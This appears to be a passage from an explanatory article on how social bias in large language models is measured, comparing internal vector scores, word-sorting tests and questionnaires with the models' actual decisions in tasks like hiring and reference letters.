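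Prama and colleagues also compared the vectors for "they" in the generated sentences. The conservative and liberal vectors were only 0.13 apart, while each was nearly 0.6 from the vector generated without a political identity. These distances mostly show that both sides were writing about politics. Projecting the vectors onto moral and threat dimensions would show whether one side's "they" was more hostile, and in what way.

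### Whether hidden associations matter

Researchers disagree about what a bias score means if the model's answers seem fair. Some argue that internal associations matter because training a model to be polite can hide them without removing them. Others argue that a score isn't evidence of harm unless it corresponds to something the model does.

The best evidence that politeness can hide bias comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, for instance, it said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then adapted the IAT by asking models to write one of two group labels next to each word in a list. They scored the answers as

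bias = share of group A's words that fit the stereotype + share of group B's words that fit the stereotype − 1

In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1. Such biases appeared for 19 of 21 stereotypes across the eight models tested.

An extreme score doesn't necessarily mean a strong association, because even a slight preference for one label can lead a model to sort every word the same way. The researchers therefore also tested the models on decisions. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one. The hidden bias therefore affected decisions, at least when the models had to choose between two people.

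This supports the claim that fair answers can be misleading, but not necessarily the use of vectors to check them, because Bai and colleagues used only prompts and responses. Their word-sorting measure correlated with embedding-based measures and predicted the models' decisions better. This may be partly because the word-sorting and decision tasks both ask the model to match two groups with two kinds of words.

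Changing a model's internal workings gives more direct evidence that its internal associations affect its output. For example, adding a threat direction to hidden states made simulated encounters more hostile. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) searched four open models for the internal connections that contribute most to "us versus them" bias, which they measured by comparing the probabilities of positive and negative next words in prompts about 165 identities. Altering those connections reduced the bias score more than altering the same number of random ones.

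But the alterations also made the models substantially worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible continuations and predicting ordinary text. Some of the reduction in bias could be a side effect of this general damage, since a model that predicts words poorly may also separate positive from negative words less sharply. The important connections also changed after further training, even on the works of Shakespeare, so an internal measure validated on one version of a model may not work on the next.

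Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' finding across hundreds of models is still the strongest evidence about embeddings for the view that scores need behavioural consequences. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar problem with questionnaires. They gave 17 models established psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women (sexism), recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users (racism), and gave advice about everyday dilemmas (morality).

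The test scores correlated weakly or even negatively with the models' behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and generosity, a pattern that can hurt women in hiring. Larger models tended to get better racism scores than smaller ones from the same family but behave worse.

The questionnaires had passed some of the usual checks. Models that scored higher on racism also tended to score higher on sexism, as people do. The correlation was 0.47, but with only 17 models it would have to reach about 0.49 to be significant at the 5% level. The answers could also change with the order of the answer options. When the researchers reversed the order, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answers to only 28% of the racism questions.

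Jung and colleagues tested models' self-reports, not their vectors, so their study doesn't show that embedding scores fail. Trained politeness should have the most effect on answers to blunt questions about women or Black people. The results show both that a score can fail to predict behaviour and that polite answers can hide bias.

Behavioural tests cover only the tasks that someone thought to try. A model could pass tests of hiring and housing decisions and still treat a group unfairly when it summarizes asylum claims. A high bias score might be a reason to test those summaries, though it wouldn't show whether they were unfair.

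A more direct way to settle the dispute would be to compare several versions of one model that do equally well on standard bias tests but have different internal scores, using a task that played no part in choosing the score. If the higher-scoring versions treated the groups less equally, the score would have detected something the standard tests missed. Using versions of one model would also help keep k, the link between score and behaviour, roughly constant.
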